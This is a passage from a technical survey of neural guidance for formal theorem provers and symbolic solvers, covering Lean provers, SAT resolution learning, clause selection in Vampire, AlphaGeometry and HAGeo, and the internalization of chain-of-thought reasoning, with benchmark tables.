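| 7 | 1,640,000 | 887,700 | 28,800 |
| 9 | 1,640,000 | 928,200 | 30,300 |

Most of the growth came from adding statements. A second pass over the same 270,000 statements found 25% more proofs, but two further passes over the 882,000 found only 4% more. Some of these extra proofs must be due to luck, since every pass made another 16 attempts at each unsolved statement.

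As in Hex, the resulting prover outperformed the one that had supplied its first training examples. It solved 57.6% of the problems in miniF2F's test set with 32 attempts at each, while the DeepSeek prover that had written the first proofs solved 50.0%. On PutnamBench, a much harder set of Putnam problems, Goedel-Prover solved only 7 of 644, even with 512 attempts at each.

Checking the proofs took a lot of computation. Writing about 28 million proofs in a round took 64 GPUs six hours, and checking them took 8,000 CPUs ten hours, or about ten CPU-seconds per proof.

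Goedel-Prover's success depended partly on how a statement was worded. In one example, two translators formalized the same problem about an even function. One wrote the condition f(−x) = f(x) directly, while the other first defined a property called "IsEven" and then used it. Both translations were reasonable, but Goedel-Prover proved the first in 14 of 16 attempts and the second in none. On another problem, the second translator's version was easier to prove. Training on both styles gave slightly better results than training on either alone, averaging 44.7% over three benchmarks compared with 43.3% and 43.8%.

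### Long and clumsy proofs

Because the kernel checks only correctness, a model can learn any bad habit that doesn't break a proof. Lin, Tang and colleagues saw this when they trained Goedel-Prover further with two methods that also learn from wrong attempts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of attempts, one correct and one wrong. GRPO is a version of the method in the previous section that compares each attempt with its group's average. Both methods made proofs longer and filled them with `try`, a command that runs a tactic and continues even if the tactic fails.

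| Training | Average proof length | Uses of `try` per proof | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 298 | 1.50 | 57.5% | 62.7% |
| DPO | 486 | 10.89 | 60.3% | 64.6% |
| DPO favoring short proofs | 308 | 1.11 | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| GRPO | 355 | 5.16 | 60.5% | 63.1% |

In the third row, the correct proof in each pair was the shortest one available. This removed nearly all the padding but kept most of the gain at 32 attempts, so the padding wasn't responsible for most of the improvement. But with 3,200 attempts, much of the advantage over plain imitation disappeared. Lin, Tang and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the model's proofs less varied, which matters more when there are many attempts.

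Some methods deal with clumsy proofs earlier in the process. AlphaProof's scoring favors short proofs, and when two tactics lead to the same state, AlphaProof keeps the one that is shorter and faster to run. Kripner and Straka prune unnecessary steps before training. A trained prover can also shorten proofs that people have written. GPT-f found 23 shorter proofs of theorems already in the Metamath library, and the library's maintainers adopted them.

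### Reasoning before the tactic

GPT-f and AlphaProof go straight from a goal to a tactic. A mathematician would usually think first, but that thinking doesn't appear in a finished formal proof, so a model trained only on proofs never sees it. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Lean-STaR*, added it back. They showed GPT-4 about 52,000 goals from Mathlib together with the tactic that had worked, and asked for a thought that could have led to it. They then trained a smaller model to write a thought t before each tactic a. The probability of a tactic in state s becomes

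π(a|s) = Σ_t π(a|t, s) · π(t|s),

so the model can reach the same tactic through many different thoughts.

With 32 attempts per problem, the model solved 29.5% of miniF2F when it predicted tactics directly and 32.8% when it wrote thoughts first. Two rounds of expert iteration raised the second figure to 34.8%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to direct prediction, because the thoughts used for training came from a stronger model and the model wrote more in each attempt. A proof could also succeed when a thought was wrong. In one case, the model made an arithmetic mistake in its thought, but a Lean tactic did the actual calculation.

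For a while, provers that combined fast suggestions with search still did better on hard problems than provers that mixed formal proof with explanations in ordinary language. Hubert and colleagues compared AlphaProof, which is of the first kind, with two 2025 provers of the second kind. Kimina-Prover Preview scored 80.7% on miniF2F but only 1.6% on a set of Putnam problems, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 88.9% and 5.3%. AlphaProof scored 27.9% on the same Putnam problems in two TPU minutes.

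Provers that reason at length have since solved far more problems. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, released in July 2026, trained by trying to prove or disprove statements over many rounds, reading Lean's error messages and revising. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 587 of the 672 problems now in PutnamBench when each attempt could use four million tokens, but only 493 with a million, 244 with 200,000 and 44 with 50,000. The weights were the same throughout, so the network needed long attempts to use most of what it had learned.

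In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) also compared settings on a fixed model, running Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 Putnam problems with a low and a high setting for how much it reasons before acting. It solved 89 problems at $20.63 each on the low setting and 99 at $5.34 each on the high setting. Reasoning longer cost less overall because the model sent far fewer bad attempts to Lean.

These experiments are evidence that quick suggestions are a poor substitute for reasoning on hard problems, even when Lean catches every mistake. The network's quick predictions still matter, because a chain of reasoning is a long series of them, and improving them improves the reasoning.

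### General models and open problems

The strongest results now come from general-purpose language models working with Lean. The system in *h1* lets a model edit a Lean file, shows it the errors and remaining goals after every edit, and keeps it working until it has a valid proof or the money runs out. A language model periodically summarizes what has worked and what hasn't, and work continues from that summary. The system doesn't prescribe a search tree or a plan. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems in one run each and the other two with extra attempts.

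Cheaper models do well in the same setup. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights are public, solved 598 PutnamBench problems at about $1.08 each, while Leanstral solved 587 at about $4 each. On 100 formalized research conjectures with known solutions, DeepSeek, with a spending limit of under $0.30 per problem, matched AlphaProof's score of 50, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.

Moalla and colleagues can't tell how much of this comes from the models having seen benchmark problems in training. Recent competitions are a cleaner test. GPT-5.2 solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Seed-Prover 1.5, a specially trained prover, as solving 11 of the same Putnam problems and two other systems as solving all 12.

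Open problems are an even cleaner test, because they have no known solution for a prover to remember. In January 2026, Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof settling a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem recognized as solved autonomously by AI. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reported solutions to 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. By October, h1 had settled eight more problems from a list of 236 targets marked as open, some of them variants of Erdős problems.

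Tsoukalas and colleagues' full system, AlphaProof Nexus, combines fast and slow methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof sketch in Lean, leaving gaps that it can call AlphaProof to fill. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message, and Gemini revises the sketch. When AlphaProof couldn't prove one lemma, Gemini split it into three smaller ones, and AlphaProof proved them all. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that the system stores AlphaProof's verdicts so that agents working on the same problem can share them.

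Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested parts of the system separately on the nine solved Erdős problems. A basic version, in which Gemini worked with Lean but without AlphaProof, also solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof's tree search on its own solved none. The basic version also solved none when it used smaller Gemini models, so writing out the reasoning doesn't by itself explain the difference. A frontier language model also has far more weights than AlphaProof and contains far more mathematical knowledge. The comparison also favored the full system, because the test consisted of problems it had already solved.

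AlphaProof was still useful as an assistant. Adding it to the basic version made the search more efficient on two of the six problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues report in detail, and made little difference on the other four. One of the two was Erdős problem 125, on whether a set of whole numbers built from restricted digits in base 3 and base 4 has positive lower density. The full system performed much better on this problem than the basic version, and all sixteen of h1's attempts at it ended with Lean timing out.

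## Can a purely symbolic solver be the teacher?

A purely symbolic solver can be the teacher. It follows rules that people programmed and contains no neural network, but its answers can serve as a network's first training examples. The network may then imitate the solver, choose the solver's next step, or suggest something the solver has no rule for. In experiments so far, networks have been more useful for helping a solver than replacing it.

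### Copying a solver's proofs

Propositional satisfiability, or SAT, is the easiest case to follow. A SAT problem is a list of clauses, such as "p or q" and "not p or q". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. If the answer is yes, the choice itself is a certificate, since anyone can try it out. If the answer is no, a resolution proof can show this. The resolution rule takes two clauses that disagree about a variable x and combines what is left of them:

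from A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x, infer A ∨ B.

If x is false, A must be true, and if x is true, B must be true. The proof is complete when the rule produces the empty clause, which no assignment of truth values can make true.

The table shows a proof that four clauses contradict each other. Each row is also a training example, with the available clauses as the input and the pair the solver chose as the target.

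| Available clauses | Pair that the solver resolved | New clause | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: p ∨ q, 2: ¬p ∨ q, 3: p ∨ ¬q, 4: ¬p ∨ ¬q | 1 and 2 | 5: q | 0.98 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 and 4 | 6: ¬q | 0.99 |
| 1 to 6 | 5 and 6 | empty clause | 1 |

Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues, in *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability*, a 2024 paper, trained a network called NeuRes on examples of this kind. NeuRes scores every pair of clauses that the rule can combine and resolves the pair with the highest score. The training loss is

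L = −(1/T) Σ_t γ^(T−t) · log p(y_t),

where T is the number of steps in the solver's proof, y_t is the pair that the solver resolved at step t, and γ is 0.99. Later steps count slightly more because a formula tends to get easier as the proof adds clauses to it.

Even this tiny proof shows a drawback of copying a solver. Of the six possible pairs at the start, four begin a three-step proof. The other two produce q ∨ ¬q or p ∨ ¬p, which are useless because they are always true. But the target is the pair 1 and 2, so the loss penalizes the other three good choices in the same way as the two useless ones.

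Ghanem and colleagues partly dealt with this by letting the network attempt each training formula itself. The original proofs came from BooleForce, a conventional SAT solver, and whenever the network found a shorter one, that became the new target. The network shortened 90% of the proofs, which cut the total steps in the training data by 32%. On new unsatisfiable formulas, its success rate rose from 95.2% to 100%, and the average length of its proofs fell from 1.67 to 1.15 times that of BooleForce's.

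The full version of NeuRes trained on 8,000 formulas with resolution proofs and 8,000 with satisfying assignments. It produced a valid proof or assignment for 98.2% of new formulas with 40 variables. NeuroSAT, an earlier network, trained on millions of formulas labeled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. It found assignments for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, and it could predict that a formula was unsatisfiable but not prove it. This suggests that proofs are a much richer training signal than yes-or-no labels, though the two networks also differ in design.

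A program checks every certificate NeuRes produces, but Ghanem and colleagues acknowledge that NeuRes can't compete with industrial SAT solvers. It may be most useful for shortening proofs, since long proofs are harder to store and check. When NeuRes performed its three highest-scoring steps at a time and then deleted the unnecessary ones, its proofs were on average 57% as long as BooleForce's.

### Learning which clause to use next

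First-order logic can also express statements about all objects of some kind, so it covers much more mathematics than SAT. Provers for it, such as Vampire and E, assume that the conjecture is false, convert this assumption and the axioms into clauses, and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. They keep an active set of clauses already combined with each other and a passive set of clauses still waiting. At each step, the prover moves one clause from the passive set to the active set, combines it with the clauses there, and adds the results to the passive set. Vampire can generate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds, so finding a proof depends heavily on which clause it selects next. By default, it alternates between the oldest waiting clause and the one with the fewest symbols.

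*ENIGMA* (2017) describes a system that learns from E's past proofs which clauses to select. After a successful search, each clause that E selected is a positive example if the proof used it and a negative example otherwise. If E selected 5,000 clauses and the proof used 40, the search provides 40 positive examples and 4,960 negative ones. Clauses that E derived but never selected get no label. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023) explains that this reduces the training data from millions of clauses to thousands. A negative clause may still be useful, because another proof of the same theorem might have used it.

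*Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance* (2019) applied ENIGMA to the whole Mizar library, a large collection of formal mathematics written for the Mizar proof assistant. After several rounds of proving and learning, the guided prover solved many problems that had previously gone unsolved within a short time limit.

For Vampire, Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, used more of the information in each search. The training program goes back to every moment when Vampire had to choose and compares all the clauses that were waiting. If the network gives clause C a score of l_C, its probability is

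π(C) = exp(l_C) / Σ_D exp(l_D),

where the sum runs over the whole passive set. Training then raises log π(C), averaged over the waiting clauses that later became part of the proof. For example, three clauses with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If only the second clause belongs to the proof, the loss is 1.41, and training raises its score relative to the other two.

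Vampire's default rule guides the searches in the first round, and the network guides them from then on. This is expert iteration with a hand-built prover supplying the first examples. A network that started from random scores also ended up better than the default rule, but not as good as one that had begun by learning from it. (Other researchers have used Monte Carlo tree search to guide a different type of prover, but Suda notes that such reinforcement learning projects had not substantially improved on the best provers.)

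Guidance can make up for a less efficient set of inference rules. Vampire normally restricts which parts of a clause it may combine, which limits the number of new clauses. Chvalovský, Suda and Urban removed those restrictions in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (2026), and Vampire's success rate on TPTP, a standard problem collection, dropped from 55.3% to 40.4%. With a trained network choosing the clauses, the unrestricted version solved 61.3%. The normal version with its own trained network still did better, solving 70.3%.

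### What the guidance costs

Running a network inside a solver takes time away from the search. ENIGMA kept this time short with a fast classifier that used simple features of each clause. Suda's network does its slowest work, processing the whole problem as a graph, only once at the start. It then computes each new clause's score from stored results for the clause's parents and parts. It also delays scoring new clauses until Vampire has to choose one, because Vampire often discards or simplifies them first.

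Suda gave Vampire 30 billion processor instructions per problem, or about ten seconds. The network used 11.6 billion of them on average, leaving 61% for everything else. If every selection takes the same amount of work, the network must reduce the number of selections by a factor of about 1.6 (1/0.61) to make up for the time it uses. On problems that Vampire solved both with and without the network, it reduced selections by a factor of 5.5 on average. The strongest version solved 20% more problems outside its training set than the default strategy did.

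The network hurts performance on very easy problems. Loading it and reading the problem take so long that the guided prover solves nothing in the first billion instructions, roughly a third of a second. The network is more useful on hard problems. In a longer experiment, Suda's guided prover solved 130 problems that no system had solved when TPTP last rated its problems, including 49 with no record of any system ever solving them.

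Chvalovský and colleagues repeated the training on problems from four other collections. Three come from the libraries of the proof assistants Mizar, Isabelle and Coq, and the fourth is TPTP. They tested each guide on problems it hadn't trained on, except the TPTP guide, which they tested on its training problems.

| Collection | Problems | Solved by default | Solved with a trained guide | Increase |
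|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 | 27.6% |
| Mizar | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
| Coq | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | 93.5% |

These gains didn't carry over between collections. A guide fully trained on one usually made Vampire perform worse than the default on the other three. The one exception was a TPTP guide that helped on Mizar problems, but TPTP includes 1,840 problems from Mizar, and the benefit disappeared when Chvalovský and colleagues left them out of the training data. They suspect that the networks mostly learn to handle how each collection translates mathematics into clauses, rather than how to prove theorems in general. A single guide trained on all four collections achieved 95% to 101% of the separate guides' scores, but it took 17 days to train.

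Past proofs can also provide training data for premise selection, the task of picking facts that are likely to help a prover. A large library can contain hundreds of thousands of theorems, far too many to include at once. The facts used in a proof become positive examples for that theorem, and other available facts can serve as negative ones. *ENIGMA* credits learned premise selection with most of the earlier progress on large libraries. The task is still a major difficulty. Chvalovský and colleagues cite an evaluation in which learning-guided provers solved about 75% of Mizar problems when given only the facts from the human proof, and about 60% when they had to pick from everything earlier in the library.

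### Adding points that the solver can't invent

A network that selects clauses changes the order in which a prover tries inferences, but the prover could in principle have made the same choices without it. Geometry problems often require something that a solver's rules don't provide, such as an extra point in the diagram. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model suggests these points.

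AlphaGeometry's deduction engine applies geometric rules and solves linear equations relating angles, ratios and lengths, until it can't deduce anything new. This usually takes seconds. For example, the engine can't prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C if it has only those three points. But if the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC, then the sides of triangle ABD equal those of triangle ACD, and the engine can finish the proof.

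To train the language model, Trinh and colleagues needed many proofs that use such auxiliary points, and very few existed in a suitable format. They therefore had the engine produce proofs first and worked out afterwards what each one proved:

1. Generate a random diagram. Suppose it contains a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the midpoint D of BC, and an unrelated point E.
2. Run the engine to deduce everything it can, and record which facts led to each new fact.
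3. Pick one of the conclusions, such as the equality of the angles at B and C, and trace it back to the premises that it depends on. It depends on AB = AC and on D, but not on E, so discard E.
4. Check which of these premises are necessary to draw the points in the conclusion. The conclusion mentions only A, B and C, and the triangle can be drawn without D.
5. Remove D from the premises and make "construct D, the midpoint of BC" a step of the proof.

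The result is a theorem that doesn't mention D and a proof that introduces it. The engine could prove the theorem only because D happened to be in the random diagram, but the language model learns to add D itself. In general, the auxiliary constructions are the premises that the proof needs but that aren't necessary to construct the objects in the conclusion. Finally, the program reruns the engine with auxiliary points left out to check whether the proof works without them.

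Trinh and colleagues used 100,000 processors for three days to produce 100 million different theorems, 9 million of which had auxiliary constructions. They trained a language model with 151 million weights on all the theorems, then trained it further on the 9 million. To solve a problem, the model and the engine take turns, with the model adding a construction and the engine deducing what follows. The table shows how many of 30 olympiad problems the engine solved with different sources of auxiliary points.

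| Source of auxiliary points | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| Language model trained only on proofs with auxiliary points | 21 |
| Language model without the extra training on those proofs | 23 |
| Fully trained language model | 25 |

Training the language model on ordinary deductions raised the number of problems AlphaGeometry solved from 21 to 25, even though the symbolic engine does all the deducing when the system solves a problem. This is probably because an added point is useful only if the engine can deduce something from it, so training on the engine's deductions helps the model propose useful points.

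*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems covering all olympiad geometry from 2000 to 2024. Its engine solved 16 of them without a language model. The system also handled geometry alongside AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad. Hubert and colleagues explain that Lean's library lacked so many geometric concepts that they couldn't state many of the geometry problems in Lean.

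The language model still depends heavily on search. When the engine did the deductions but there was no search tree, the model solved only 2 of 26 problems that required auxiliary points with its most likely suggestion, and 9 with 32 random samples. The model had trained on whole proofs, so Chervonyi and colleagues also asked it to write them without the engine. Most of the individual steps were correct, but the model couldn't produce a complete proof.

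### Is the network necessary?

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, did as well as AlphaGeometry without a neural network. Their deduction engine solved 15 of the same 30 problems by itself, and 25 when they repeatedly added random auxiliary points and reran it. Their full program, HAGeo, solved 28 by using hand-written heuristics to choose points based on coincidences in the diagram. For example, if the midpoint of two points lies on an existing circle, that midpoint is a candidate to add. The program made up to 4,096 attempts per problem on a 64-core machine.

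HAGeo's success doesn't prove that AlphaGeometry's language model was useless, because HAGeo also has a better engine. That engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can prove that two points with different definitions are the same point, which AlphaGeometry's can't. With the older engine, the language model solved 25 problems and hand-written heuristics solved 18, although those heuristics were more rigid than HAGeo's. Duan and colleagues didn't try a language model with the newer engine, which solved 28 problems with good heuristics and 25 with random points. AlphaGeometry 2, which has a fast engine and stronger language models, solved all 30 problems, so a network may still help with the hardest ones, but it also used far more computing power than HAGeo.

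Duan and colleagues then collected 409 harder problems. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of them. With 2,048 attempts per problem, random points solved 204 and HAGeo solved 263. To fit AlphaGeometry onto the same machine, they had to limit its search to 16 candidates at a time, compared with 512 in the original experiments, so its score probably understates what it can do.

So some of AlphaGeometry's success on the 30 problems must have come from trying many points with a good engine, rather than from knowing which points to try. The training history of AlphaGeometry 2 is consistent with this, since one of its language models solved 27 of the 50 problems after only 250 training steps.

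Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof of a 2020 olympiad problem. One step assumes that three points lie on a line, which the proof never establishes. The researchers suspect a programming error. The engine that produced this step also generated AlphaGeometry's training proofs, so some of them may contain similar mistakes.

### Keeping the solver and learning when to call it

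Sometimes it is better to call the solver directly than to distil it. Isabelle users who get stuck can call Sledgehammer, which selects hundreds of facts that might be relevant and passes them to several automated provers, including E and Vampire. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer records the facts that the proof used and rebuilds it in a form that Isabelle's kernel can check.

In *Thor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) taught a language model when to call Sledgehammer. Their model was bad at choosing premises. Only 1.9% of its steps that required a choice of premises advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of its other steps. In the human proofs used as training data, they put a marker meaning "call Sledgehammer" in place of each step that Sledgehammer could do. In a proof that √2 is irrational, for instance, one step uses two library facts to show that a number is even. The model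 learns to output the marker there instead of the names of the facts.

On 3,000 theorems from Isabelle's archive of proofs, the language model alone proved 39.0% and Sledgehammer alone proved 25.7%. At least one of the two proved 48.8%. Thor proved 57.0%, so some proofs needed both the model's steps and Sledgehammer's. Jiang and colleagues also trained the model on the original steps, with the names of the facts left in, while still calling Sledgehammer whenever the model tried to write such a step. This version proved 55.4%, so learning to name the facts had no benefit when Sledgehammer handled those steps anyway.

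Thor's scores on miniF2F are low by current standards, but they allow a comparison with expert iteration. On the test half of the benchmark, Thor raised its language model's score from 24.2% to 29.9%, while expert iteration had raised a similar model's score in Lean from 24.6% to 29.6%. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the same amount of expert iteration in Isabelle would take 500 TPU hours and 100 hours of human work. Thor needed almost no extra training, because the archive already shows which steps came from Sledgehammer. Expert iteration did better on the validation half, scoring 33.6% to Thor's 28.3%, but Jiang and colleagues rely on the test half because researchers can use validation problems to choose between models. A prover could also use both methods.

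### When is distilling worth the cost?

Instead of training a network, one can often run the solver for longer or with different settings. Chvalovský and colleagues spent about a day searching for five Vampire configurations that complement each other. Without a network, the five together solved 10,719 TPTP problems, almost as many as the 10,864 that the default configuration solved when guided by a trained network. But trying all five can take five times as long per problem.

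A guide is therefore most valuable when time is short. After a 20-day search for good configurations, Chvalovský and colleagues compared a schedule of unguided configurations with one that could also use guided ones. With about ten seconds per problem, the schedule with guided configurations solved 76.1% of TPTP and the unguided one solved 67.8%, a relative improvement of 12.2%. With half an hour or more per problem, the improvement was only 4.1%. Ten seconds is a realistic limit for someone waiting for an answer in a proof assistant, while half an hour might be fine for an unsolved problem.

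Whether training is worthwhile also depends on the number of problems to be solved. Training the TPTP guide took about a day and a half on 120 cores, or up to 4,300 core-hours. In the same computing time, the solver could make about 1.3 million unguided attempts of 12 seconds each. For a few hundred problems, letting the solver run longer would take less computation. Training is worthwhile for a tool that thousands of people use every day, provided their problems resemble the ones in the training data.

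## Can a network learn to answer without writing out the steps?

A network can learn to skip the written steps on some tasks, including multiplying nine-digit numbers. For this to work, its few layers must be able to compute the answer in a single pass, and training must find that computation. Training on questions and answers alone often doesn't find it, even when it exists. Starting with the written steps and gradually removing them can work much better, but the resulting network is often less accurate than one that writes everything out, especially on unfamiliar problems.

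### Removing the steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, call the gradual method stepwise internalization. They first train a language model to write its full chain of thought, followed by the answer. They then delete the first few tokens of the chain from the training examples, train some more, delete a few more tokens, and continue until only the question and answer are left. If x is the question, z_1 to z_m are the tokens of the chain, y is the answer and s is the number of tokens removed so far, the loss is

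L = −log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x).

A small parity problem shows why this helps. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the input has five bits and the answer is the parity of the first, third and fourth, but the network isn't given those positions. The chain of thought is the running parity after each bit that counts. For the input 1 0 1 1 0, those three bits are all 1, so the running parities are 1, 0 and 1.

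| Stage | Input | Target output | What the first output token depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 | Bit 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 | Bits 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 1 0 | 1 | Bits 1, 3 and 4 |

Each stage adds one bit to a calculation that the network can already do. A network that starts at stage 3 has no earlier calculation to build on. Knowing two of the three bits leaves the answer equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network that has found two of the right positions scores no better than one that has found none. With five bits there are only ten possible sets of three positions, but with 25 bits there are about 5.2 million possible sets of 12.

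The training is easily disrupted because each deletion suddenly changes the task. Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer, which keeps running statistics about earlier updates, after each deletion. They also removed tokens ahead of schedule about 2% of the time, so that the next stage wasn't completely new. In tests on seven-digit multiplication, accuracy collapsed without either of these measures and never fully recovered. Training also failed when they deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8. Deleting from the end of the chain worked much worse than deleting from the beginning, possibly because the last steps depend on all the earlier ones and leave the network few positions in which to do the computation. Of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed.

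The table compares the finished networks with networks trained only on answers and networks that wrote out their steps. GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems.

| Task | Model | Answers only | Stepwise internalization | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Nine-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
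| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The multiplication result is striking because GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, while the written chain for nine-digit numbers is about 246 tokens long. The internalized network was 11 times faster than the one that wrote the chain, though it left no steps to inspect. On 11-digit numbers it couldn't internalize the whole chain, but with part of the chain removed it still got over 70% right at four times the speed.

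Results on the word problems were weaker. Phi-3 was the best of the three models when it wrote out its steps, but internalizing them raised its score only three points over training on answers. So a model that reasons well in writing doesn't necessarily internalize that reasoning well.

### Removing all the steps at once

Yu and colleagues ran several slow methods on Llama-2-70B-chat and discarded the intermediate text. They then trained the same model on the final answers, skipping the gradual stages.

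They assumed that they had no correct answers to check against, so they used consistency as a filter. For questions with short answers, they took a majority vote, as in the last-letter task from the opening section, and dropped any question without a majority. To judge which of two responses was better, they ran the slow method twice, swapping the order of the responses, and kept only the pairs for which it picked the same winner both times. Accuracy on the last-letter task was 98.0% with the filter and 87.5% without it. Some of the gain didn't depend on the slow method, since training the model on majority votes among its own direct answers raised accuracy from 30.0% to 69.5%.

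| Slow method | Test | Direct answer | Slow method's score | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Remove bias from the question, then answer | Trivia with misleading opinions | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judge several criteria separately, then combine | Agreement with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
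| Chain of thought | GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The judging method saved the most computation. It originally took about 2,100 tokens per comparison, and the distilled model needed four.

Training a network to answer GSM8K's math word problems without writing out a chain of thought failed completely. The only explanation Yu and colleagues give is that mathematics needs a very different kind of reasoning from the other tasks. That is plausible, because the other methods mostly reword or evaluate text, while a word problem may require several calculations that each depend on the one before.

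But the training data was also poor. The majority vote filtered out almost nothing, keeping 7,461 of about 7,500 questions, and only 56.8% of the answers it kept were correct. Deng and colleagues used 378,000 training examples for the same benchmark, and their Mistral model reached 38% when trained on answers alone, without the gradual removal of reasoning steps. The models differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that better data would have prevented much of the failure.

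### Later attempts with language models

*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the same model. The teacher sees the question and a chain of thought that led to a correct answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. Like DAgger, this trains the student on situations that its own choices lead to. A student trained to imitate the teacher's text did worse on problems unlike those in training.

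On GSM8K, the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 scored 94% when it reasoned at length, using about 2,300 tokens per problem. Without the long reasoning, it scored 86% before this training and 92% afterwards, when it used about an eighth as many tokens. The improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that the model can solve these problems without writing out the steps, because a response of nearly 300 tokens has plenty of room for them.

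Graph coloring was a harder test. The task is to color the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same color.

| Qwen3-4B on graph coloring | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning (teacher) | 92% | about 6,000 |
| Student before training | 29% | about 1,500 |
| Student trained to skip all the reasoning | 12% | about 70 |
| Students trained to skip 30%, 50% or 70% | 96–97% | about 3,000–4,000 |

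Training the model to skip part of the reasoning made it faster and more accurate than its teacher, but training it to skip all of the reasoning made it worse than no training.

Other researchers keep the intermediate steps but represent them as vectors inside the network instead of as words. *SIM-CoT* (2025) distinguishes three ways to train such models: Coconut uses only the final answer, CODI distils the reasoning as a whole, and SIM-CoT supervises each hidden step, which makes training more stable.

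### Which procedures are easy to internalize?

Word problems make it hard to tell why a method failed, because they require many skills at once. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore studied simple machines that move from state to state as they read a list of inputs. Most were counters. A counter of order n adds each input to its current state and keeps the remainder after division by n. For example, a counter of order 7 that starts at 0 and reads 3, 5 and 6 moves to states 3, 1 and 0. The network had to give the final state after 15, 20 or 25 inputs.

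Tsilivis and colleagues trained each kind of network 30 times and counted how many runs exceeded 95% accuracy, since a run usually learned the task or did no better than chance. Training on final states alone failed, but networks trained on all intermediate states succeeded and also did well on inputs drawn differently from the training data. Stepwise internalization often succeeded with only four layers, and sometimes with one.

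A one-layer network can't use a separate layer for each of the 25 steps. For a counter, it could instead add all the inputs at once and then take the remainder, because they can be added in any order. Internalization also worked on a machine that tracks rearrangements of three objects, where the order of the inputs matters.

Further experiments support the idea that the networks do the work in parallel. Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers on the counter of order 7, adjusting the width to keep the total number of weights about the same. The shallow, wide networks succeeded more often than the deep, narrow ones, and those with 25 layers did poorly.

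Counters of prime order 11 and 13 were harder to internalize than counters of order 14, 15 and 16, even in much wider networks. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that ease of internalization depends on the order's factors. A network can split a counter of order 15 into two smaller ones, of orders 3 and 5, and work out the final state from their two remainders. They proved that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can simulate any counter this way for T steps, with a number of layers that grows with log T and a width that grows with the sum of the order's prime-power factors. That sum is 3 + 5 = 8 for order 15, but 13 for order 13. The theorem doesn't explain why order 16 was easier, since 16 is a single prime power and can't be split this way.

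### Why accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs

The internalized counters were much less reliable when the test inputs had unusually high or low totals. Tsilivis and colleagues closely followed two runs, with counters of orders 3 and 4, and accuracy on such inputs kept falling as they removed more of the chain. Extra layers helped the counter of order 2 but didn't solve the problem for orders 3 and 5.

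Their explanation is that internalization changes the calculation the network has to learn. When a counter of order 3 writes out every state, each step adds two numbers from 0 to 2. There are only nine such sums, and the network sees each one many times. When it answers directly after 25 inputs, it may have to find the remainder when a total anywhere from 0 to 50 is divided by 3. With random inputs, about 95% of these totals fall between 17 and 33, so the network rarely sees the rest.

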